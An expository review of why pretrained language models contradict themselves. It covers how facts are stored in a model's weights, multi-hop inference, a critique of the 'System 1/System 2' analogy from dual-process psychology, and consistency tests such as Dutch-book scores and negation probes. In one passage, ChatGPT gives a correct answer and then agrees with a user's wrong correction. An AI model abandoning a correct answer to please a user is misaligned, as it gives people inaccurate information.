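# Why Pre-trained Language Models Reason Inconsistently, and Whether "System 1 and System 2" Explains It

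## Consistent deduction and how a language model stores facts

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. In doing so, it learns many facts, which it can usually reproduce. Drawing conclusions from those facts is a separate and much less reliable ability. Suppose a model answers "yes" to both "Is a raven a bird?" and "Do birds have wings?". Together, these answers imply that ravens have wings. Yet the same model may contradict them when asked a reworded question ("Does a raven's body include wings?") or a negated one ("Is it true that ravens lack wings?"). Real models make similar errors. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites Llama 2 70B, a model that Meta released in 2023, which answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?".

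The most popular of several explanations for such lapses, borrowed from psychology, is that language models have fast intuition but lack slow logic. Before testing any explanation, we need an exact definition of "consistent" and an account of how a network stores a fact.

### What counts as consistent

Four statements are enough to define the terms.

1. Ravens are birds.
2. All birds have wings.
3. Ravens have wings.
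4. Ravens have no wings.

The step from 1 and 2 to 3 is a deduction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* calls a deductive argument valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are true. The raven argument is valid, and it is also sound if we leave aside the extinct moa, a bird that had no wings. A valid argument can have an absurd conclusion if its premises are false. For example, if all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, then all toasters are time-travel devices. An invalid argument can also reach a true conclusion. Suppose someone argued during John Paul II's lifetime that he must be a pope, since popes live at the Vatican and so did he. The conclusion was true, but the same form of argument leads from "basketballs are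 round" and "the Earth is round" to "the Earth is a basketball". A true conclusion is therefore poor evidence that a person or a model reasoned well to reach it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* counts a set of statements as logically consistent if all its members are true in at least one possible world. Statements 1, 2 and 4 cannot all be true in any world that contains ravens, although any two of them could be true together. A tester who compares answers only in pairs will therefore miss the contradiction.

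Deductive closure is a stronger requirement than consistency. The closure of a set of statements is everything that follows logically from them, and the set is closed if it already contains all of this. Statements 1 and 2 on their own are consistent but not closed, because 3 is missing. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models, which assign probabilities to statements. A model is coherent if all the statements it gives high probability are logically compatible. It is complete if, whenever it gives high probability to P and P implies Q, it also gives high probability to Q. A model with both properties is closed under deduction. Nobody fully meets this standard, because it requires what philosophers call logical omniscience. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy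 notes, ordinary people do not even recognise every theorem of elementary logic. Missing a remote consequence is therefore no great failing, but it is puzzling when a model misses one that is a single step away.

None of this is the same as accuracy. Here are three imaginary models and their answers to four questions.

| Question | Truth | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are ravens birds? | yes | yes | no | yes |
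| Do all birds have wings? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Do ravens have wings? | yes | yes | no | no answer |
| Do ravens lack wings? | no | yes | yes | no answer |
| Correct answers | | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Consistent? | | no | yes | yes, but not closed |

Model A is the most accurate and the only one that contradicts itself. Model B gives a perfectly coherent description of a world that does not exist. The two properties do meet at the top: a model with no wrong answers must be consistent, because the actual world makes all its answers true. Anywhere below that, high accuracy guarantees surprisingly little. Suppose a model is right on each question with probability $p$ and its errors are independent. It contradicts itself on a question and its negation whenever it gets exactly one of them right, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$. At 95% accuracy that is 9.5%, or nearly one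 pair in ten. (Real errors are not independent, so this shows the size of the gap and predicts nothing about a particular model.)

A contradiction also reveals an error without an answer key. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) use this in *Is This Your Final Answer?* to build a measure that doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct. They put an irrelevant sentence before a question and record how far the model's answers shift. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they state that artists may release an EP in any year of their career. Because a model can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, they treat it as a mixture of world views, each with its own probability. The degree to which a statement $f$ entails a statement $g$ is then 1 minus the total probability of the views in which $f$ is true and $g$ is false. Suppose views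 in which ravens are winged birds have a total probability of 80%, views in which they are not birds have 15%, and views in which they are birds without wings have 5%. Then "ravens are birds" entails "ravens have wings" to degree 0.95.

### From text to stored facts

Pre-training is the long first stage of building a language model. The network takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token which actually came next becomes more probable. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training pushes down the sum

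$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Some older models, such as Google's BERT, learn to fill in masked words anywhere in a sentence instead, with much the same consequences.

That sum has no term for truth or implication. If the text contains "Birds have wings", training raises the probability of "wings" after "Birds have". It raises the probability of "Ravens have wings" only if that sentence also occurs in the text, or if the change in the weights happens to carry over to it. Akyürek and colleagues write that standard training gives high probability to the statements in the data but not necessarily to their logical consequences.

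The weights are where a fact ends up, and researchers call what the weights hold parametric knowledge. How it gets out again depends on the network's structure. Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers: 28 of them in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each token has a vector of numbers, its hidden state, and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, the state of token $i$ after layer $l$ is

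$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one next token.

In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) gives an idealised example of how a model processes the words "Michael Jordan plays". An attention component carries the feature "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where an MLP combines the two into a single feature for Michael Jordan. The weights leading out of that feature activate others, such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". Attention then moves the result to the position of "plays", making "basketball" the likely next token. On this account, a fact is a link from a trigger to some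 content, and the link has no effect until the trigger appears. Beckmann compares the link to a dispositional belief, the kind a person holds even while asleep, and the activated feature to a belief currently in mind.

It is less clear where in the model the links are stored. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) collects studies that place them in the MLPs, but Choe and colleagues trace recall in Qwen models mainly to attention in the earliest layers. The location therefore seems to vary with the architecture.

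### Premises in the prompt and premises in the weights

When a prompt contains the whole raven argument ("Ravens are birds. All birds have wings. Do ravens have wings?"), both premises are in the input, and attention can link the two occurrences of "birds" directly. If the prompt is only "Do ravens have wings?", the word "bird" doesn't appear. To deduce the answer, the network has to get from "raven" to "bird" using one stored link, then use "bird" to trigger another.

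Deducing a conclusion from premises in the prompt is a different task from deducing it from facts the model has stored. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pretrained Language Models (Yet) Reason Deductively?*, supply the premises. Their raven items read "A bird can fly. A raven is a bird", and they vary the wording ("A fowl can fly. A raven is a fowl") or negate the conclusion. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, withhold the premises at question time, because people can also draw inferences without having every relevant fact repeated to them. A model can do well on one task and badly on the other. Akyürek and colleagues describe one that cannot give Charlie Chaplin's age at death, yet answers correctly once the prompt includes the years 1889 and 1977.

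When a test relies on stored premises, a model may recall the correct answer rather than deduce it, because a sentence such as "Ravens have wings" probably occurs somewhere in the training text. Invented facts avoid this problem. The usual way to get them into the weights is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a small, chosen set of texts. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, either fine-tune a model on sentences such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" or place the same sentences in its prompt. They then test whether the model concludes that glon are less dangerous than femp.

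A hop is one fact lookup, so an inference that needs two stored facts in a row has two hops. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the hops as A → B and B → C, with the question going straight from A to C. B is the bridge entity, the answer to the first lookup, which the second lookup needs. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned on the fact that Lena Hart, an invented person, is a citizen of Japan. "Who is the head of state of the country she is a citizen of?" takes one hop from Lena Hart to Japan and another from Japan to its head of state. Japan is the bridge, and it appears in neither the question nor the answer. In the question about the raven's wings, the bridge is "bird".

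The model can handle the bridge in two ways. In written reasoning, or chain of thought, it outputs the intermediate steps before the answer: "Ravens are birds, and birds have wings, so yes." Each token it writes becomes input to the next forward pass, so writing "birds" puts a premise stored in the weights into the prompt and gives the model more passes through its layers. In unwritten reasoning, which papers call latent, the model answers "yes" at once, and any inference has to happen between the layers. Unwritten reasoning matters even for models that write out their steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model able to take two hops per written step could reason twice as deep as a model that takes one, using a chain of the same length.

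### Candidate causes

There are at least five reasons a model can have both premises in its weights and still fail to draw the conclusion. Several can apply at once, but they predict different patterns of failure.

A model may store a fact in its weights and still fail to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish encoding a fact from knowing it. A model encodes a fact if it gives the right completion more than half the time in at least one setting that resembles the original text, such as a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. It knows the fact only if it also passes that threshold on each of four questions, two in the direction of the source text and two in reverse. For example, a model might complete a passage about the band Oasis with the name of the Boardwalk club, where they played their first gig, but fail to name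 the band when the question starts from the club. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) concludes that failure under one form of request does not show that the model never learned the fact. If retrieval is the problem, the model should make the right inference when given the missing premise.

The model may instead have learned something narrower than the rule. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models may track which words occur together. Lampinen and colleagues show how this can look like logic. After "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", word association alone makes "All X include Z" a likely continuation, which happens to be valid. With "some" in place of "all", the same association leads from "some birds are pets" and "some pets are dogs" to "some birds are dogs", which doesn't follow. A model can also learn a rule too broadly. Kassner and colleagues include symmetry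 among their six rules, with the example that if Barack married Michelle then Michelle married Barack. A model that applied symmetry to every relation would be wrong about most of them. If this is the cause, models should succeed on material close to the training text and fail on new combinations, even when the premises are in the prompt.

Interference can occur because networks represent far more features than they have neurons, so features share neurons, which researchers call superposition. If "raven" the bird overlaps with the Ravens, the Baltimore football team, activating one may partly activate the other, and training that alters one may damage the other. This happens only if the overlap is large enough to activate the wrong content. Superposition alone is not enough, since Beckmann notes that weights can still encode an association between two directions that are spread over many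 neurons. Interference would show up as errors that spread to facts the training was not meant to change.

Depth also limits multi-hop reasoning, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers and the second hop cannot start until the first has produced its bridge. On Shi's account, the second hop reads the bridge in the middle layers, so a bridge that forms only near the output comes too late. Zhang and colleagues describe a related problem, in which the lower layers form the bridge but the upper layers never learn to look up a fact from it, because training on single facts only required them to pass on a finished answer. This overlaps with the earlier concern about rules, since the network would have the lookup ability in some layers but need it in others. Both accounts assume that the hops run in layer order, which *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) disputes. If too few steps are the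 problem, extra passes should help, and failures should increase with the number of hops.

The last candidate is the training objective. Pre-training rewards the probable continuation, which in ordinary text is usually the believable one. Believability and validity mostly agree, but the golden toasters example has a valid conclusion that is ridiculous, and the pope example has a believable conclusion that does not follow. The objective also gives inference no special weight. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, observe that controlled studies of two-hop reasoning train a network to predict only the answer, whereas a language model has to predict every token. A model with this problem should err towards believable conclusions, and should do better on nonsense words, where no conclusion is more believable than another.

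Few experiments isolate a single cause. Placing the premises in the prompt removes the need to recall them from the weights, so any remaining error suggests that the model misapplied the rule or was swayed by plausibility. Having the model write out its reasoning both helps with recall and adds sequential steps, so an improvement could come from either.

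## The claim that language models have only System 1

The popular explanation is that language models have fast intuition but lack slow logic. Unlike the possible causes discussed so far, which concern networks and their training, this explanation borrows from a theory of the human mind. Part of its appeal is that psychologists have already done much work on the theory. However, they disagree about how much of it is still valid, and the researchers who brought it into AI have not all made the same claim.

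### Two kinds of thinking

Dual-process theories hold that human thought comes in two kinds. The version most relevant to language models comes from the psychologist Steven Sloman. *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning* (Sloman, 1996) starts with someone working out change at a cash register, who sometimes knows the answer immediately and sometimes has to do the arithmetic. Sloman attributes the immediate answer to an associative system, whose computations reflect similarity and what tends to occur close together in time. He attributes the calculated answer to a rule-based system, which operates on symbols with logical content and variables. Because of the variables, a rule about "all X" applies to any X, familiar or not.

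Sloman's main evidence is that people can believe two contradictory answers to the same problem. *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?* (Gigerenzer and Regier, 1996), a reply to Sloman, describes the most famous case. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination as a student, and choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 80% to 90% choose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. When an experimenter explains this, people accept the point, but their first answer still feels right.

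Sloman uses contradiction as evidence that a mind has two systems, which is awkward for AI researchers who use it as evidence that a model has only one. The two uses are compatible, since a purely associative system could also contradict itself whenever a change of wording triggers a different association. But the human finding does not by itself show what errors a mind with one system would make.

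Keith Stanovich introduced the names "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999 as labels that favoured no particular theory. Daniel Kahneman's bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made them famous. In the popular version, which Jarrett (2016) summarises in *Your mind's fast and intuitive "System One" is capable of logic*, System 1 decides quickly by intuition, and System 2 can correct it if a person has the time and makes the effort. The usual illustration is this puzzle: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? Most people first think of 10 cents. But if the ball costs $x$ dollars, then $x + (x + 1) = 1.10$, so $x = 0.05$, and the ball costs 5 cents.

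Evans and Stanovich, leading defenders of dual-process theory, no longer use the labels "System 1" and "System 2". In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), they object that "System 1" suggests a single system in the brain, when it covers many unrelated automatic processes, such as recognising faces and carrying out well-practised habits. They write of Type 1 and Type 2 processing instead, and distinguish the features that define each type from those that often accompany it.

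| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | autonomous; does not need working memory | needs working memory; cognitive decoupling and mental simulation |
| Typical features | fast, parallel, associative, nonconscious, tied to context, biased | slow, serial, rule-based, conscious, abstract, correct |

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds information while using it. An autonomous process runs whenever its trigger appears, whether or not the person wants it to. Cognitive decoupling is the ability to keep a supposition separate from one's beliefs. A person needs it, for example, to reason about golden toasters without coming to believe they exist. Nearly all the features in the popular account ("fast", "associative", "biased") come from the bottom row.

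Theorists also differ over how the two types interact. Sloman argues that they work in parallel and sometimes conflict. Evans and Stanovich, like Kahneman, are "default-interventionists", who hold that Type 1 supplies an answer and Type 2 may then intervene.

### Belief bias in people

The human evidence that matters most here is about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument more valid because its conclusion is believable. Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people in 1983 whether conclusions followed necessarily from their premises. Evans and Stanovich give the acceptance rates over three experiments:

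| Argument (paraphrased) | Valid? | Believable? | Accepted as valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No police dog is vicious; some highly trained dogs are; so some highly trained dogs are not police dogs | yes | yes | 89% |
| Nothing nutritional is cheap; some vitamin tablets are; so some vitamin tablets are not nutritional | yes | no | 56% |
| Nothing addictive is cheap; some cigarettes are; so some addictive things are not cigarettes | no | yes | 71% |
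| No millionaire works hard; some rich people do; so some millionaires are not rich | no | no | 10% |

The cigarette argument is easy to mistake for a valid one because its premises imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, and its conclusion is the same sentence with the terms reversed. It has the same form as the millionaire argument, so only the content can explain why 71% of people accept the cigarette argument and 10% accept the millionaire argument. People respond to both validity and believability: averaged over the table, validity raises acceptance by 32 percentage points and believability raises it by 47.

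That alone does not show that there are two kinds of process, because one process that weighed two considerations could produce the same numbers. Evans and Stanovich concede this, and base their case on manipulations that push the two effects in opposite directions. When people have to answer quickly, logical accuracy falls and belief bias rises. If a time limit only made the task harder, people would guess more, which would shrink both effects.

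Mental load has a similar effect. In *Dual Processing in Reasoning*, De Neys had people reason while doing a second, mentally demanding task. The load hurt their reasoning when their beliefs conflicted with logic, but not when their beliefs favored the correct answer. This is what one would expect if answering from belief takes little effort and reasoning logically takes more.

Evans and Stanovich also report that people of higher cognitive ability resist belief bias better, but only when they are told to reason logically, so some belief bias probably reflects how people understand the task. They add that brain imaging shows different regions are active when people answer by logic and when they answer by belief.

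Shubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) cite an experiment by Evans, Handley and Bacon (2009) in which showing people the problems for less time did not increase belief bias. They conclude that belief-based reasoning may be slower and less automatic than theorists usually assume.

A fluent explanation given after the fact is weak evidence of how someone reached an answer, which matters here because much of the AI debate is about models' explanations of their own answers. In the Wason selection task, participants see four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7, and are given the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. They must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule. The generally agreed answer is A and 7, which about 10% choose. Many choose A and 3, apparently because the rule mentions them. Evans and Stanovich report that these participants then justify the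 choice in terms of the task's logic, and say they know of nobody who has ever cited a bias as the reason for a wrong answer.

### What the critics say

The most common criticism is that the features in the table do not consistently occur together. Keren and Schul made this point in 2009, and Kruglanski and Gigerenzer added in 2011 that six two-way contrasts allow $2^6 = 64$ combinations, of which only two should occur if the contrasts really marked out two systems. Evans and Stanovich call this a straw man because no theorist they know of requires perfect alignment, and one defining contrast is enough to separate two types. They still grant much of the criticism. They list as fallacies both the idea that Type 1 processing always causes the biases and Type 2 always produces the correct answers, and the idea that a fast response must be a Type 1 response.

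The reply works, but it narrows the theory for anyone who wants to use the theory elsewhere. The remaining claim is about working memory and supposition, and it no longer includes the idea that one half of the mind is illogical and the other half does logic.

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also argue that there is no need for two systems because intuition and deliberation both follow rules. Evans and Stanovich agree that both follow rules, since any automatic process that a computer can model does so in some sense, but they reply that two mechanisms can both follow rules and still be different. Their logic seems right to me, but it also means that being "rule-based" cannot be what distinguishes System 2, though AI researchers often use the term that way.

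Gigerenzer and Regier criticized the distinction itself. They wrote that Sloman had merged several older contrasts, which can classify the same process differently. A Bayesian belief network, for example, reasons by combining many soft constraints, which makes it associative in Sloman's terms, but it also explicitly follows the rules of probability, which makes it rule-based. They advised keeping only the narrow definition, under which an inference is associative if and only if overlapping features or closeness in time can account for it.

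They also doubted that contradictory beliefs reveal two systems. About 30% to 40% of people seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a teller and not a feminist. On that reading, they break no rule of probability when they judge it more likely that she is a teller and a feminist. In 2004, Osman argued more broadly that the evidence for dual-process theories is consistent with a single system.

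A serious challenge to the popular picture came from researchers who still work within dual-process theory. De Neys proposed in 2012 that System 1 produces logical answers as well as associative ones. Gronchi and Perini (2024) explain in *Dual-process theories of thought as potential architectures for developing neuro-symbolic AI models* that a person who senses a conflict may be noticing two intuitions that disagree, one from association and one from elementary logic. Jarrett reports a similar "hybrid model" from researchers who found that fast thinking can be logical. If that is right, a model with only System 1 could still be logical, and its failure to draw a one-step inference needs further explanation.

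### How the idea reached AI

Psychologists borrowed ideas from neural networks before AI researchers borrowed System 1 from psychology. Sloman framed the question as a choice between two kinds of computer model, networks that pass activation around in parallel and programs that manipulate symbols in sequence. In a 2003 review, Evans likened the way System 1 learns to the way neural networks learn. So when AI researchers observe that a neural network resembles System 1, they are partly repeating a comparison that psychologists had already made.

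Sloman's distinction incorporated several earlier ones, including one that Geoffrey Hinton made in 1990. Hinton distinguished inferences that a neural network completes in a single settling, when its units reach a stable state once, from inferences that need several settlings in a row. Gigerenzer and Regier thought Hinton's distinction was much clearer than Sloman's own, and different from it. AI researchers later used the names "System 1" and "System 2" for both distinctions, some for one pass versus many and others for associations versus symbols.

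Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, gave a talk in 2019 called "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning". Gronchi and Perini credit the talk with matching System 1 to neural ("subsymbolic") processing and System 2 to symbolic processing. Goyal and Bengio argued in 2020 that AI systems would benefit from System 2 processing.

Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, applied the idea directly to language models. They called the leading models of the day "single systems" with "weaknesses akin to those exhibited by the human System 1". Their example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which answered 10 cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle. When they changed the total to $1.20, $1.30 and $1.70, it answered 20, 30 and 70 cents, but the correct answers are 10, 15 and 35. It was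 evidently subtracting a dollar each time. To remedy this, they added a small symbolic program that checks the network's sentences for consistency.

By 2025, a different remedy had taken over. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in their survey *From System 1 to System 2* that ordinary models such as GPT-4o "operate in a manner similar to System 1 reasoning", while newer models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem step by step before answering, emulate "the slower, more deliberate reasoning associated with System 2 thinking". On this view, a neural network acquires a System 2 by learning to write more before it answers, without a symbolic program.

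Belle and Marcus (2026) disagree in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. They relate their approach to Kahneman's two systems and argue that logic depends on abilities such as substituting one symbol for another, which models do unreliably. They conclude that a logical solver "distinct from the LLM machinery" is "unavoidable". Their evidence includes a planning benchmark by Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues (2022) and comes mostly from studies published in 2025 or earlier, so it shows little about what newer models can do. They claim that symbolic parts are necessary for progress, not that they are sufficient.

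Gronchi and Perini's example of language models lacking logic shows how loosely people apply the System 1 diagnosis. In November 2023 they asked ChatGPT how often the digit 9 appears from 1 to 100. It correctly answered 20, but agreed when they told it the answer was 19. They attributed this to the difficulty probabilistic models have with plain facts. But the model's first answer was correct, and it changed that answer when a user disagreed, which people also do, and not only when they are thinking fast.

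Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, applies the labels the other way around, calling language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce text slowly, one token after another. Roitman's System 1 consists of small models that output a decision, such as whether an email is spam, in one or a few passes. Roitman gives GPT-4 as an example of System 2, while Li and colleagues place it among the models that work like System 1. Neither classification is a factual mistake, because Roitman is comparing GPT-4 with a spam filter and Li and colleagues are comparing it with o1.

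### Three claims under one name

"Language models have only System 1" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The **similar-errors reading** is that language models make the mistakes that people make when they answer by intuition. GPT-3's answer of 10 cents is evidence for it. Better evidence would be a model whose acceptance rates on arguments like the four above resembled the human ones, with an effect of validity, an effect of belief, and more errors on the cigarettes argument than on the millionaires argument. Mistakes that hurried people do not make would count against this reading. Llama 2 70B seems to have made one when it agreed both that an albatross is an organism and that it is not. Failures on problems where intuition gives the correct answer would also count against it, since De Neys found that cognitive load did not hurt people's performance on those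 problems.

Even if language models made exactly the same errors as people, the cause would be unclear. The models learn from text that people wrote, so they could reproduce human errors without the human process behind them. By psychologists' own standard, a pattern of errors shows what influences an answer, but evidence of separate processes requires a manipulation that changes one influence and not the other.

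On the written-reasoning reading, an immediate answer is System 1 and a written chain of thought is System 2. Writing out the steps should then help most where intuition misleads, as time to think does for people, and cutting the chain short should bring the intuitive errors back. A general rise in accuracy would be weaker support, because it could come from better recall. It would count against this reading if a model could reliably chain several inferences without writing anything down, or if written reasoning left belief bias in place and merely justified the biased answers, as Wason's participants justified theirs.

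Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 thinking by working memory and decoupling, not length, so a chain of thought that wandered from one association to the next would be slow but still Type 1. The text a model has written so far is a plausible stand-in for working memory, since it holds intermediate results for later use. Experiments would have to test whether the model can decouple, that is, reason from a premise it takes to be false without letting its stored knowledge influence the conclusion.

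The **neural-versus-symbolic reading** is that neural networks are System 1 by nature and need a separate symbolic reasoner as their System 2. This is the strongest of the three claims and the easiest to refute. Supporting it would require evidence that networks fail on new items and new combinations even with more data, larger networks and written reasoning, and that these failures disappear when a solver does the deduction. A single network that learned a rule and applied it systematically to new material without a solver would refute the claim that networks are System 1 by nature, though solvers could still be more reliable in practice.

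Psychology supports this reading less than the terms "System 1" and "System 2" suggest. Whatever System 2 is, in humans it runs on networks of neurons. A symbolic solver also behaves differently from human Type 2 thinking. According to Evans and Stanovich, beliefs bias Type 2 thinking too, by influencing which supporting or refuting cases a person looks for, whereas a solver has no beliefs. A solver may be just what a language model needs, but the argument for it has to come from results with solvers.

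The two readings also conflict. If o1 and its successors gained a working System 2 by learning to write at greater length, a separate solver is not needed. Belle and Marcus could answer that such models often call a code interpreter, which they count as a symbolic component, though they note that it is debatable whether an interpreter counts in the same way as a logical solver. Any test between the two readings therefore has to control which tools the model can use.

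### One process, run for a short or a long time

A recent rival to dual-process theory keeps fast and slow thinking and drops the second system. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, set out to explain social norms, and model a person as something like a language model that acts by completing patterns. A single network $p$ produces the next thought or act:

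$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid o_t, z_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the person observes and $z_t$ is what they currently have in mind. Each output can enter $z$ and shape the next one. Intuition is a short run of this process, and deliberation is a long one. In the bat-and-ball problem, "10 cents" is a probable immediate completion, while "5 cents" usually comes after a longer sequence that begins with the two equations.

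The account explains much of the human evidence. Someone who has to rehearse digits keeps putting them back into $z$. This interrupts long chains of reasoning but not short ones, so mental load favours the habitual answer. Repeating a sequence gradually encodes it in the network's weights. People who have often gone from "if it's raining, the ground is wet" and "it's raining" to "the ground is wet" come to do it in one step, which would explain logical intuitions. On this account, the sense of conflict that De Neys describes is a state in which $p$ gives substantial probability to two incompatible answers.

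It also allows for cases in which thinking longer makes things worse. In experiments by Kahan and colleagues, participants read a table of results whose obvious interpretation was wrong. When the table was about gun control instead of a skin cream, partisans tended to misread it in favour of their side, and people who were good with numbers could be better at explaining away results they disliked. This is a problem for the popular picture of a rational System 2 that corrects a biased System 1, but much less of a problem for Evans and Stanovich, who say that Type 2 thinking can be biased.

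Leibo and colleagues write that their theory captures the difference between fast and slow "by construction", but this is also its weakness as an explanation of people, because a process that can learn any sequence of steps can accommodate almost any finding after the fact. The theory is also somewhat less unified than it sounds, because they assign memory, the contents of $z$ and the network $p$ to different systems in the brain. The imaging results that Evans and Stanovich cite might fit either theory.

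The single-process account, however, is close to literally true of language models. One set of weights produces both the immediate answer and the long chain of thought, and the length of the chain can vary by a single token. Evans and Stanovich treat differences of degree as differences in the *mode* of thinking, which do not establish two *types*. Better answers from longer chains are therefore not enough to show that written reasoning is System 2, since Leibo and colleagues would expect them too. The kind of error would also have to change, with the model showing belief bias in its immediate answers but judging arguments by their validity once it starts to write. The single-process account predicts instead that the gains will be gradual, that some long chains will rationalise a bad first answer, and that with enough practice the model will make inferences in its immediate reply that it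 once had to write out.

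## Consistency checks on finished models

The simplest way to look for contradictions is to question a model as it is. A tester picks statements whose logical relations are certain, asks about each one in a separate conversation, and counts the sets of answers that cannot all be true. In a single conversation, the model has access to its earlier answers and can match later ones to them. The tester needs no answer key, so the method works even on questions nobody can answer yet.

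Most published tests use one of four relations.

| Check | Statements | Contradictory answers | Coherent probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A: "Oslo is in Norway"; A′: "Norway is the country Oslo is in" | yes to one, no to the other | P(A) = P(A′) |
| Negation | A; not-A: "Oslo is not in Norway" | the same answer to both | P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 |
| Implication | B: "Oslo is in southern Norway"; A | yes to B, no to A | P(B) ≤ P(A) |
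| Conjunction | A; C: "Bern is in Switzerland"; "A and C" | yes to both parts and no to the whole, or yes to the whole and no to a part | P(A and C) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(C), and at least P(A) + P(C) − 1 |

Many recent tests use probabilities because yes-or-no answers don't show how badly a model contradicts itself. A model that is 51% sure of a statement and 52% sure of its negation barely contradicts itself, but it answers "yes" to both, just like a model that is 99% sure of each.

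### The betting test

Suppose a model gives "Oslo is in southern Norway" a probability of 0.8 and "Oslo is in Norway" a probability of 0.6. These probabilities are inconsistent, because the first statement implies the second and so cannot be more probable. A bettor who treats them as fair prices for tickets that pay 1 if the statement is true would buy the "southern Norway" ticket for 0.8 and sell the "Norway" ticket for 0.6, spending 0.2 overall. If Oslo is in southern Norway, the bettor collects 1 and owes 1, for a loss of 0.2. If it is elsewhere in Norway, they collect nothing and owe 1, for a loss of 1.2. If it is outside Norway, neither ticket pays and they lose 0.2. The bettor therefore loses at least 0.2 in every case, and anyone who takes the other side of both trades gains at least 0.2.

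A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when it is coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution fits all of them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn this into a score, the largest profit a bettor can guarantee with a total stake of 1:

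$$\ell_\infty(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i \,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for statement $i$, and $b_i$ is the stake on it, negative for a bet against. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if statement $i$ is true in possible outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. The minimum gives the bettor's worst outcome, and the maximum is over the bets, to make that worst outcome as good as possible. In the Oslo example, the bettor stakes 0.5 on each ticket and is guaranteed a profit of 0.1. The score is also the distance from the model's probabilities to the nearest coherent set. In the example, that set has both probabilities at 0.7, so each moves by 0.1.

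### Early tests with fill-in-the-blank models

The first well-known checks used models that fill in a missing word. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) inserted "not" into factual sentences with a blank and tested whether the model's first choice changed. It should change, since no word makes both "A beagle is a type of ___" and "A beagle is not a type of ___" true. BERT-large put "dog" in both. On about 20,000 facts from relations where each subject has one right answer, BERT-large kept the same first choice for 45% of the pairs. ELMo, an older kind of network, kept it for 89% in the larger of the two versions tested. A changed answer was not always a good sign, however. BERT-large repeated its answer for only 0.3% of birth dates, but the negated pattern is so rare in ordinary text that its answers were often nonsense.

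Kassner and Schütze's second test put a misleading word in front of the sentence. BERT-large completed "Birds can ___" with "fly" but "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk". They used only sentences that the model had completed correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. On the same kind of relation, a randomly chosen word lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points, and a wrong answer of the right type ("Somalia?" before a question about where Munich is) lowered it by 48. Accuracy fell most, by 60 points, when the word was a wrong answer that the model had already ranked highly, and it still fell by 41 with twenty filler sentences in between. They concluded that BERT may mostly be matching its input to similar text. They assumed that such a word would not mislead people, but did not test any people.

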